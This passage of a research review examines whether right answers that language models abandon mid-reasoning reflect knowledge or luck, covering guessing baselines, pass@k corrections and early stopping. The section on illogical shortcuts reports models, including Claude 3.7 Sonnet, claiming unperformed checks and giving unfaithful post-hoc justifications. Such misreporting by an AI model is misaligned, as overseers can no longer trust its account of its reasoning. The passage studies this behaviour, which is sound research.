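Yona and colleagues acknowledge that enumeration has one advantage over the models: it never repeats an answer, while 1,000 model attempts may contain far fewer than 1,000 different answers. A model could score lower than enumeration partly because of this repetition. On a test of factual questions, enumeration overtook model sampling once k was large enough, but in that test it had some information about each question because it used a separate list for each type of fact.

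Another of Brown and colleagues' results fits the guessing explanation. No Pythia model solved any problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in 10,000 attempts. A program that passes a set of tests is much harder to produce by luck than a correct number. Brown and colleagues suspect the models failed because they were trained on so little code, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

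These models are old. Kang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, solves 97.4% of the problems in a 500-problem version of MATH. But when any model rarely succeeds and there are few possible answers, enough attempts will produce right answers without valid reasoning.

A trace normally contains a handful of candidate answers, not a thousand, so problem-blind guessing matters less for traces than it did for Pythia. The exceptions are tests with few possible answers and methods that force an answer at many points in the trace. Dragoi and colleagues used probability problems with only 30 different answers in the test set, so by the formula for multiple choice, four different earlier guesses would include the right answer in 14% of wrong traces. If each of the 373 lines in Qwen3's average AIME trace had produced a different random answer, 37% of its wrong traces would have contained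 the right one. In practice, forced answers repeat heavily, so the true baseline is far lower, but its size depends on how many different answers each trace produced.

### Recent corrections for guessing

More recent work mostly deals with guessing by changing how success is measured. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. Setting τ at 20%, for example, excludes problems that a model solves only once in a hundred tries. On average across five kinds of mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right in 8.3% of attempts, while 14.9% of problems reached the 20% threshold and 1.1% reached 80%. These results also confirm that success is spread unevenly across problems.

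Other papers avoid conditions in which guessing is likely to succeed. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results because a few guesses would cover most of the options. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k to 32, on the grounds that a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to produce the right answer by luck. Another measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

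Other work also rescales scores against chance. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often models agree with their own earlier answers, then rescales the results so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Normalised coverage uses the same arithmetic.

*EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published parallel for wrong traces. It uses engineering problems generated by a program that also computes every intermediate quantity in the solution, which makes it possible to measure how many of these quantities a model's response states and how many would match by coincidence. For four of the 11 models, responses with a wrong final answer still stated between 46% and 59% of the quantities, while coincidence would account for at most 17.5%. After rescaling to correct for coincidence, at least 35% to 50% remains. However, a model can get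 several of these intermediate quantities right without ever reaching the answer.

### Why a trace differs from a set of fresh attempts

The own-ability baseline treats the candidates in a trace as independent attempts, which they are not. A model that misreads a problem at the start may repeat the misreading in every later candidate, though it might read the problem correctly in a fresh attempt. Such shared errors make a trace less likely to contain the right answer than the same number of fresh attempts, so the baseline is too high and can hide latent knowledge.

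Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this effect across separate rounds. They had models answer the same problem up to eight times in a row, with earlier answers visible, and compared the results with independent attempts. On AIME 2025, independent attempts did better even when the researchers used an answer key to pick the best answer from each set. The correct answer to one problem was 735, but Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both the seventh and eighth rounds, using almost the same argument.

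Longer inputs were not the main cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before a programming problem barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. Gu and colleagues conclude that seeing earlier answers makes models explore less. The effect could be stronger within one trace, because its candidates share even more text than these rounds did.

Levi offers a simple way to allow for this dependence by replacing the number of attempts with a smaller effective number. The i-th attempt counts as 1/iᵏᵃᵖᵖᵃ of an independent one, and a higher kappa means the attempts are more closely related. If kappa is 0.5, four attempts count as about 2.8, and with p = 0.1 the expected hit rate falls from 34% to 25%. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and researchers would have to estimate kappa for real traces.

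Unlike fresh attempts, most of the candidates that Kang and colleagues extracted also only repeated the one before. A model that writes the answer 15 four times while checking its work has made one guess, so counting all four would set the baseline too high. Researchers should count each distinct answer only once.

That creates a bias in the other direction, because fresh attempts can repeat one another, while the different answers counted in a trace cannot. In the earlier example, the model gives 15 a probability of 45% and the correct answer, 18, a probability of 35%. If it ends on 15 after one earlier candidate, a fresh attempt would be 18 with a probability of 35%, but a candidate that had to differ from 15 would be 18 with a probability of 35/55, or 64%. A trace could therefore beat the own-ability baseline simply because the model switched to a different answer after rejecting one.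 A fairer baseline would draw fresh attempts until they contained as many different answers as the trace, leaving out its final one.

Which bias is larger depends on the task. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) found that backtracking within one trace did worse than independent attempts on CountDown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, but better on Sudoku. This may be because a wrong entry in a Sudoku grid eventually produces a contradiction that shows where to look next, while a failed sum in CountDown gives little indication of which sum to try instead.

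The number of candidates must also be measured on wrong traces alone, because an average over all traces could be too high or too low. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 AIME traces by Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024, wrong traces had nearly five clusters of backtracking on average, compared with fewer than two in correct traces. A backtrack need not produce a new answer, but wrong traces probably go through more answers than the average trace. But Kang and colleagues found that models propose fewer candidates on harder tests, which produce more of the wrong traces.

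A fresh attempt by a reasoning model is a whole trace, including any checking, while a candidate answer within a trace may come after only a few lines. Success rates from complete traces could therefore set the baseline too high. The effect seems small on average, since Kang and colleagues found that reasoning after the first candidate raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. But when a model is struggling, it may reason less before later candidates than before the first, so the effect could be larger for those.

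### Correcting an invented set of wrong traces

This example uses invented figures to show how the correction works. It has 200 wrong traces on problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A researcher has run 20 fresh attempts at each problem, and the problems fall into three groups, with the same number of correct attempts for every problem in a group. Candidates are the distinct answers that appear in a trace before the final one.

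| Problems (invented) | Correct attempts out of 20 | Wrong traces | Earlier candidates per trace | Expected traces with a hit | Observed traces with a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10 | 40 | 2 | 30.5 | 30 |
| Hard | 2 | 80 | 4 | 29.5 | 36 |
| Very hard | 0 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All | | 200 | 3.6 on average | 60 | 70 |

The right answer appears in 70 of the 200 traces, or 35%. Problem-blind guessing would produce fewer than one such trace, so the model's candidates clearly reflect the problems. For the own-ability baseline, the researcher applies the estimator to each problem. The result is 76.3% for the medium problems and 36.8% for the hard ones, which makes 60 expected hits, or 30%. The observed rate is 5 percentage points higher. Rescaled in the same way as normalised coverage, that excess is 7% of the 70 points between the baseline and 100%.

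Pooling the problems would lead to the opposite conclusion. The average success rate, weighted by the number of wrong traces, is 14%. With 3.6 candidates per trace, the formula gives an expected rate of 42%, and the observed 35% would seem to fall short.

A low success rate could explain even the four hits on the very hard problems, which look like the best evidence of latent knowledge because the model never solved those problems in 20 attempts. A rate of 1.3% would be enough to produce four hits in 80 traces, and 20 attempts would miss a rate that low 77% of the time. The researcher would need several hundred attempts per problem to rule it out.

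The hard problems account for most of the remaining excess, with 36 hits against 29.5 expected. That excess could become a shortfall, depending on how often wrong answers repeat. Suppose that 12 of the 18 wrong attempts at each hard problem gave the same answer as the trace's final one, and the other six were all different. Drawing fresh attempts until they contained four different answers besides the final one would include the right answer 79% of the time. The expected number of hits would then rise from 29.5 to 63, well above the 36 observed. Such a shortfall could occur because errors are shared within the traces, or because the model usually keeps a right answer once it has found one.

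## Was the right answer derived or only mentioned?

The baselines apply only to whole sets of traces, so researchers have to examine the text leading up to each right answer to see whether it gives good grounds for that answer.

A model counting the divisors of 180 might only list 18 as a number to try, as in the bare version of the trace, or derive it from the prime factors, as in the worked version. It might also get 18 from an invalid rule, such as "divide the number by ten", which works for 180 but not for 100. The prime-factor derivation is the best evidence of knowledge, because the same steps would give the right count for other numbers.

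### How unsound reasoning reaches right answers

Yona and colleagues found invalid reasoning behind nine of the ten correct Pythia-12B answers they inspected, and newer models make similar errors. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) groups such cases from a small Qwen3 model by type of error. In a "numerical coincidence", an unsound method happens to give the right number. In a "miracle step", the model suddenly writes the right value after confused steps that do not lead to it.

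An error in a reasoning trace does not by itself make a correct answer a chance hit. A model that solves an equation and gets x = −5 instead of 5 will still be right if the question asks for the absolute value of x, and it will have worked out most of the solution.

### Counting only sound solutions

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K to exclude right answers with unsound reasoning. CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning. CoT-Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and correct, complete reasoning. The paper estimates it like pass@k, but counts only the attempts that meet both conditions. In the earlier example, 2 of 20 attempts were right, which gave a pass@4 of 36.8%. If only one of those two had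 sound reasoning, CoT-Pass@4 would be 20%.

Wen and colleagues used CoT-Pass@K to compare Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The base model catches up with the trained one on pass@K as K grows, and even overtakes it. Some researchers had taken results like this to mean that training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. But the trained model stays well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The improvement was less clear on two easier sets of problems, which the base model solved within a few tries, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

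Guessing could explain much of the base model's apparent success on AIME. A program that picks whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

Some of the base model's solutions reached the right answer by accident. In a problem about rhombuses with their corners on a hyperbola, the model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square. A correct calculation for a square would have given 960, but the model also misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480, the right answer. On a problem from AIME 2025, it added four areas that come to about 522 but wrote the total as 588, which was the right answer.

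### Errors by the checking model

Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to check by hand, so they used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. Given the problem and a solution, it looked for errors and gaps and classified the reasoning as sound or unsound. It checked each solution three times, and the researchers report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times.

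Suppose the judge accepts an unsound solution 20% of the time, independently on each of three checks. The solution will pass at least once 49% of the time, at least twice 10% of the time, and all three times 0.8% of the time. If the judge also rejects sound solutions 20% of the time, requiring three passes will exclude 49% of them.

A large K makes false acceptances more serious, because a single one is enough to count the problem as solved. If 10 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, at least one will almost certainly pass under the most lenient rule, but the chance is only about 8% under the strictest. The trained model scored highly even under the strictest rule, which makes its lead more credible. But all three checks come from one model, so they may all miss the same errors. In the 588 example, the judge's published comments identify the wrongly calculated areas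 but not the faulty sum.

The judge also applies a demanding standard. A model can have some grounds for its answer and still be rejected for lacking a proof. When asked for the maximum of an expression, the base model tried x = 1 and y = −1, got 1/4 and gave that as its answer. The answer was right, but the judge rejected the solution because the model had not ruled out larger values.

Flawed reasoning can accompany reliable answers. When Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning. It may have memorised some of these answers, but it was not guessing afresh each time.

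CoT-Pass@K applies to attempts that end with a right answer. To adapt it to abandoned answers, a researcher would judge only the text up to the point where the right answer appears. The own-ability baseline would need the same filter. Otherwise, the researcher would compare derived answers in the traces with all right answers in the fresh attempts, and could miss evidence of knowledge.

Scoring an argument's form does not replace checking whether it is valid. *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) labels sentences as claims, evidence and so on, and scores how well they fit together. The scores correlate with accuracy across many tests (r = 0.74), but on AIME, GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 (0.641 against 0.581) despite answering fewer problems correctly (82% against 92%).

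### A sudden rise in the chance of success

Sampling is a way to detect guesses without judging each step. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the potential of a partial trace as the probability that the model ends with the right answer if it continues from there, which is the same as continue-on accuracy. The paper estimates this probability from 128 continuations at each point.

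If a trace is building towards the answer, its potential should rise as the model completes the difficult steps. If the model guesses, the potential stays low until the answer appears and then jumps. In one trace by Qwen3-0.6B, the potential stayed flat through a long stretch of work that looked relevant. The model then answered 80, which was correct but did not follow from that work, and the trace included an admission of this.

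To measure how often this happens, Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and kept the correct ones, leaving out problems that a model always solved. They divided each trace into 20 parts and counted it as a guess if the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point. They ran the same analysis on MATH-500.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Guesses, AIME 2024 | Guesses, MATH-500 |
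|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 20% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 14% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 6% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 10% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 0% | 0.9% |

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of right answers when sound solutions are rare. If a model guesses correctly in 1% of its attempts at a problem and properly solves it in 4%, a fifth of its right answers are lucky. If it properly solves the problem in 49%, one in 50 is lucky. Right answers in traces that end wrong come disproportionately from hard problems, so luck probably accounts for more of them than an average over all problems would suggest.

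On GPQA, Bachmann and colleagues raised the threshold to 25%, because random guessing among four options succeeds that often. They found guesses in 19% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces and 17.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's. These rates may be too low, because a model that was purely guessing would have a true potential of 25%, and about half of the estimates from 128 continuations would be at or above the threshold.

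The rule can also misclassify a sound solution as a guess if the hardest step comes last. Steps that look easy can be hard for a model. In one trace by Qwen2.5-7B, the potential jumped after simple arithmetic that the model usually got wrong.

An abandoned answer poses a different problem because more text follows it. Bachmann and colleagues count any jump of at least 40 percentage points before the last two steps as an "insight". A lucky guess in the middle of a trace could therefore qualify if most continuations repeat it.

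### Illogical shortcuts

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for right answers that models reached through clearly illogical steps that they did not acknowledge. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult university mathematics competition, after excluding problems with easily guessed answers. For each correct response, a language model identified the steps the written argument depended on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, and the researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand.

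One problem was to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution with a, b and c all positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a "careful examination" had ruled out every n above 1. Its answer, n = 1, was right, but it had shown no such examination.

These shortcuts recur too often on the same problems to be random slips. The overall rate was 18.8%, but it was 65% when the researchers reran problems on which they had already confirmed a shortcut. The three reasoning models took shortcuts less often than their ordinary counterparts, by about 17 percentage points. Memorised answers cannot explain all the shortcuts, because some appeared on problems from the 2024 exam, which the models could not have seen in training.

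In separate conversations, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same steps to be illogical. A model that can recognise a bad step might therefore drop a right answer because it noticed that its argument did not support that answer. This would not be evidence that the model knew the answer was correct.

### Why more attempts do not help

Unsound solutions with right answers are common well beyond these examples. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found them by manually checking solutions across several models, datasets and ways of using extra attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) defines a false positive as an incorrect solution that passes an imperfect check, such as a faulty program that passes its tests. An answer key is also an imperfect check of reasoning, because unsound reasoning can reach the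 right answer.

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being a correct program and a 5% chance of being a faulty one that passes. If the model retries until a program passes, that program will be correct two-thirds of the time, no matter how many attempts are allowed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found that weaker models therefore cannot match a strong enough one just by making more attempts. When false positives were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

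A long trace with 20 candidate answers is more likely to contain the right one than a trace with two. But if each candidate's chances of being soundly derived and of being a lucky guess stay the same, the share of right answers that were soundly derived also stays the same.

### Correct solutions that models worked out and rejected

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models abandon answers they have grounds for. The researchers built 125 interactive puzzles that models solve by clicking and dragging on a web page. A model might have to work out where a falling block will land or which objects face the same way. Random clicking almost never succeeds, so a correct solution is less likely to be a lucky guess than on a multiple-choice test.

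The researchers examined all 293 failures on one version of each puzzle by three open-weight models, whose full reasoning they could read. Claude Opus 5.5 received each trace and the correct solution, identified the wrong belief that caused the failure, and recorded how far the open-weight model got in correcting it. One researcher checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 92%.

A model counted as having reasoned out the correct solution only if it stated all or most of that solution as its own conclusion and supported it with an observation or a calculation. A question or an untested option in a list did not count. The judge's prompt in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* does not require such support.

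The stricter definition excludes correct answers that a model only mentions, as happened in a puzzle where Qwen3.8-Max had to turn the tiles of a cut-up photograph upright. Its reasoning included the correct possibility that the seams on a bench should run horizontally, but it concluded that the direction was unclear and left the tile as it was.

In another puzzle, Kimi K3 had to work out where a crate would land. It first chose a teal surface, then calculated that the crate would land on a blue one and wrote that its conclusion had changed. The blue surface was correct. But the model had misjudged that surface's height, concluded that its calculation was wrong, and clicked on the teal one.

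The models reasoned out the correct solution in 58 of the 293 failures, or 19.8%. In 36 of those 58, they returned to their original wrong belief, and in three they settled on another wrong belief. In the other 19 they ended with the right belief, but nearly always after the screen had shown that the puzzle was lost. The 36 reversals, about 12% of all failures, are the closest match to abandoned correct answers.

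These rates combine three models of very different ability, so they may not describe any one of them well. Across all versions of the puzzles, Kimi K3 solved 32.0%, Qwen3.8-Max 30.7% and Qwen3.8-27B only 5.9%, so the weakest model probably produced about 40% of the failures.

The models seldom had good reasons for going back. In 86% of the 36 reversals, they reported seeing something that was not on the screen, and in 89% they relied on invented experience of how such puzzles usually work. In the 31 failures where a model never questioned its wrong belief, the figures were 55% and 16%. Trace length may explain part of this difference, since both behaviours were more common in longer traces.

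A supported conclusion is stronger evidence than a bare mention because the model connected the answer to facts about the puzzle. But the definition doesn't require the support to be valid, and these models often invented observations. The labels also cover only the correct alternative. If the models argued equally well for wrong alternatives and dropped them just as often, their argument for the right answer would not show that they could tell it apart from the others. Labelling rejected wrong solutions in the same way would test this.

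### Whether the text shows how the model reached the answer

All this evidence depends on written reasoning, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer. A model can solve a problem internally without writing out the steps, or remember the answer from training. For example, on a problem from AIME 2024, Wen and colleagues' base model set up some formulas, wrote "After calculating the values" without calculating any, and gave the right answer, 104. The exam may have been in its training data, and a remembered answer is neither derived nor a chance hit.

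*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that give the right final answer even after researchers corrupt the reasoning before it. This still happens when the researchers remove the question, so the models cannot simply be solving the original problem again. An unsound passage before a right answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model guessed.

Conversely, a model can write a persuasive argument for an answer that it reached in some other way. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because the river is in India, which is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time arguing that the two places were too far apart to compare. Across 4,834 pairs of such questions, the worst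 model systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13% of pairs, but the rate was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for a reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this form of the problem seems rare in reasoning models.

Even a sound derivation may have little influence on what the model answers. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers gave a model correct working that ended with a wrong answer. The model repeated the wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials and gave the right one in 28%. So in the worked version of the divisor trace, the model might answer 15 because that number came last, without finding a fault in its derivation of 18.

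Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying it. Editing the reasoning can provide a further check. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used GPT-5 to make small edits to models' correct reasoning so that it implied a wrong answer without stating it. A researcher could do the same to the divisor trace by changing "5 can appear at most once" to "at most twice", which implies 27 divisors. If the model still wrote 18, it was not relying on the written calculation alone.

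## Does the model return to the right answer when its reasoning is rerun?

If a model had good grounds for an answer, it should normally reach that answer again. Researchers can test this in two ways. They can rerun the whole problem from the question alone, which shows how hard the problem is for the model. They can also resume the trace from the point where the model had the right answer, which shows how firmly it held that answer given everything it had written up to then.

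In the divisor example, a rerun begins with the question about 180, and the model may leave out a factor of 2 again. A resumed run begins just after the model has written 18. If most resumed runs end on 18, the faulty list that led to 15 was probably a chance error. If most end on another number, the model tends to abandon 18 even after writing it.

Zhou and colleagues ran both experiments in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They use the term "fresh continuations" for runs that resume from the existing trace rather than start over from the question.

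### Rerunning the whole problem

Zhou and colleagues had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, attempt each of 367 problems from MATH-500 eight times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per trace. Every 512 tokens, they forced an answer on a side branch, which left the trace undisturbed. They counted a loss when a forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens was right but the final answer was wrong. The 100 losses were 3.4% of all 2,936 traces, 4.8% of the traces with an early right answer, and 14% of the traces that ended wrong.

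*ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the steps of long traces, reports that between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a correct solution, a somewhat higher share. It also reports that models returned to a dropped approach in a fifth to seven tenths of cases, depending on the task, so many changes of direction are temporary.

In the eight-run study, the losses clustered in a few problems. If the risk had been the same for every problem, about 89 problems would have had at least one loss. Only 57 did, and the ten most affected accounted for 40% of all losses. On five problems, the model lost the right answer in at least five of its eight traces. When one trace lost a right answer, 23.8% of the other traces on that problem also lost it, compared with 2.1% when the first trace kept it.

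Zhou and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the variation in losses is between problems and most is between traces on the same problem. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) likewise found that the effect of extra reasoning on accuracy varied substantially between traces by the same model on the same question.

A right answer that appears early in five of eight independent traces is unlikely to be a stray guess. It could still reflect partial knowledge, since a model that slightly favours the wrong answer, 15, over the right one, 18, would often propose 18 and then end on 15. Reruns cannot distinguish this model from one that derives 18 properly and then makes the same tempting mistake each time, because they do not measure how firmly the model held 18 within any one trace.

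### Stopping now or reasoning on

To measure that, Zhou and colleagues compare stop-now accuracy, which they call the "commitment", with continue-on accuracy, which they call the "verdict", at the same point in a trace. The difference between them is the accuracy gained by stopping:

value of stopping = stop-now accuracy − continue-on accuracy

Their example has two traces, each with a 50% chance of ending with the right answer if it continues. A forced answer would be right 75% of the time in the first trace and 25% in the second, so stopping gains 25 percentage points in the first and loses 25 in the second. The 50% forecast is the same for both traces, so it can't be used to decide which one to stop.

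Tracking the forecast over time does not help either, because an accurate forecast of the final outcome already accounts for the good or harm that further reasoning is expected to do. If we could predict that it would fall from 50% to 40%, it should already have been 40%. Its next change therefore averages zero, whether the model is improving its answer or making it worse. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

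Stop-now accuracy has no such constraint and can drift in a predictable direction. The two probabilities must be equal at the end of the trace, because the current answer is then the final answer. In the first trace, stop-now accuracy starts at 75% and must average 50% by the end, so stopping at the start would avoid an expected fall of 25 points.

For the same reason, studying only traces that ended wrong can mislead. Out of 100 traces with an accurate 50% forecast, 50 will end right and 50 will end wrong. In each wrong trace, the forecast must fall from 50% to zero, even if further reasoning did no harm on average. Bachmann and colleagues prove the counterpart, that continue-on accuracy averaged over all traces that end right never falls from one token to the next.

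*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) illustrates such a fall by sampling 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points in failed traces by Qwen3-4B on AIME 2026. In the traces it presents, the success rate was high from early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The drop helps locate where an attempt went wrong, but it does not show that the model should have stopped, because every failed trace must lose its chance of success somewhere. The same caution applies to the "escapes" and "failed rescues" of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, which also describe where continuations end.

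### Resuming from a right answer

Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their starting points without looking at how the traces ended. For every trace in which the 1.5B model's forced answer was right at some point in the first 2,048 tokens, they used the first such point. This gave 379 starting points across all five difficulty levels of MATH-500. The model then finished the trace four times from each point, within the original token limit.

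The forced answer was right at all 379 points, and the resumed runs ended with the right answer 96.4% of the time, an average loss of 3.6 percentage points. All four runs ended with the right answer at 348 points. At least two ended with a wrong answer at 13 points, including three where all four did.

The original trace went on to a wrong final answer from only 12 of the 379 points. When the model resumed from those 12, it ended with the right answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the other points. Reruns from the 12 points accounted for nearly half of all the wrong answers in the reruns. If the original wrong answers had been pure chance, these points should have done about as well as the rest when rerun.

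The 47.9% is an average of two very different groups. In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues resumed the same 12 traces eight times each and got a similar average, 50.0%. The right answer survived in at most two runs for six of the traces, and in at least six runs for the other six. If the true rate had been 50% for every trace, about seven in ten should have had three to five successes, but none did. The right answer survived all eight runs in two traces, so the original losses there were probably flukes.

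In many of the losses, the model also seems to have kept searching without settling on any answer, rather than choosing a wrong one. In 85 of the 96 runs from the affected points, it was still reasoning when it reached the token limit, so the researchers had to force a final answer. The same happened in 28 of 96 runs from matched points whose traces had ended in the right answer. An earlier test gave the model 4,096 more tokens from each affected point, and 76% of those runs ended without an answer.

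Raising the token limit does not eliminate abandoned right answers. In a new set of traces with a limit of 16,384 tokens, 3.3% reached the right answer early but ended with a wrong one, compared with 2.5% when the researchers cut the same traces at 4,096 tokens.

The model also gave some of the right answers less consistently than the forced answers suggest. Zhou and colleagues forced those answers by greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. In the even earlier test, they instead sampled 16 forced answers at each of the 12 affected points. On average 80% were right, but at two points only 38% were, which looks like partial knowledge.

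Another point is a better candidate for an answer the model held firmly and then lost. All 16 answers sampled there were right, but only one of the eight resumed runs ended with the right answer. Even this is not conclusive, because a forced answer can simply repeat a number from the preceding text.

The forced answers that were right can include lucky guesses. If a model made a new random guess among four options each time it had to answer, its final answers would be right only 25% of the time, even on runs where its forced answer had been right. It would appear to lose 75 points of accuracy by reasoning further, although it never knew the answer. The average loss of 3.6 points suggests that few of the 379 right forced answers were guesses of this kind. Some could still have been guesses if the model solved the problem later.

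### Planted errors and expressions of doubt

The planted errors described earlier are a harder test of whether the model returns to the right answer. Most forced answers repeated the wrong number that Zhou and colleagues had planted, but when the model continued reasoning, it nearly always reached the right answer and gave the planted number only 5.0% of the time. At most of the 90 points, the planted number was the model's own most common wrong answer to the problem, so it was not obviously foreign.

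Stopping the trace based on its current answer would have ended it at the worst point. A forecast of the final outcome would have barely changed, so it would not have revealed the episode.

They also tried a sentence that offered no other answer but stated that an earlier step was mistaken, that the answer was therefore incorrect, and that the model would redo the solution. When the model was forced to answer immediately afterwards, 91.7% of its answers were still right. When it continued reasoning, 95.8% of its final answers were right, compared with 94.8% from the same points without the sentence.

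These results contrast with Wei and colleagues' experiment, in which a model usually kept the number that had replaced its guess. On the MATH-500 problems, the text before the planted sentence often contained working that supported the right answer. This fits the idea that a model is less likely to abandon an answer it derived than one it only mentioned. But these problems were also easier, and the model may have solved them again.

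If expressing doubt rarely makes the model lose a right answer, the losses that follow a "wait" may have another, underlying cause. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces by Qwen2.5 and Llama models at different stages of training. The models changed strategy partway through in about 6.3% of traces, and accuracy was generally lower when they did. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro interpret these changes as symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than insight.

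By contrast, when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted the model to try again in cases where it had been uncertain, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.4 points. A spontaneous change of approach may therefore indicate that the model is already struggling, in which case it probably couldn't reliably reach the right answer it dropped.

### How much perfect stopping would gain

At best, early stopping would catch every right answer before the model loses it. Zhou and colleagues calculated the gain in this case with a hypothetical rule that uses the answer key to stop each trace at its best checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% on 110 traces by the 1.5B model, and from 77.5% to 80.0% on 80 traces by a 7B model. Each gain amounts to two traces, so the figures are imprecise.

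Rules without an answer key did worse. None of the 44 workable versions tried on the 1.5B model improved accuracy while saving tokens. *VERS* (2026) had a similar result. On 387 questions, it waited until four forced answers in a row agreed, then compared stopping there with continuing to reason. Returning the settled answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 points. Ending the reasoning and letting the model write out an answer lowered it by 3.9 points overall and by 7.1 points when the settled answer was wrong, so the later reasoning was evidently correcting some of those errors.

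The gain of about two points is far below the 22 points that Caldarella and colleagues calculated for Qwen3 on GPQA. Caldarella and colleagues check much more often and use four-option questions, so they pick up more chance hits. Zhou and colleagues check at most eight times per trace, mostly on problems without answer options. Halving the spacing between checks to 256 tokens raised their count from five losses to seven in a set of 240 traces.

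Harder problems could also produce more losses. Zhou and colleagues found loss rates between 1.9% and 3.8% in their main tests of six models, but these used only mathematics problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters. They also tested the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, where only 12 of 120 traces reached a right answer early. None of the 12 lost the answer, but with so few cases the true loss rate could be as high as 25%.

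### Why accuracy can fall when no answer gets worse

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes a well-known pattern in which accuracy rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then declines. This seems to conflict with the finding that models rarely lose right answers, because the decline could mean that models abandon right answers as they keep reasoning.

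Many curves of this kind, however, average only over the traces still running at each length. For example, four traces might be running at 2,000 tokens, three with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. If two of the right ones finish, one right and one wrong remain, so accuracy on the curve falls from 75% to 50% although no answer has changed. This survivorship effect occurs because traces on easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, leaving those on harder problems.

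Zhou and colleagues show that any change in such a curve is the sum of two parts. One is the change in answers among traces still running at the later length. The other comes from traces finishing and dropping out of the average. They measured both between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Change in the curve | From changed answers | From traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 points | +8.5 | −16.8 |
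| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 points | +20.0 | −24.4 |

In both models, the traces that kept going improved their answers while the curve fell. The two parts had the same signs in all 11 combinations of model, test and settings. Token limits also exaggerate the drop in accuracy with length. Across all of the 1.5B model's traces, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens, compared with only 2.4 points among traces that finished on their own. The drops differed because the longest group consisted mainly of traces cut off at the limit.

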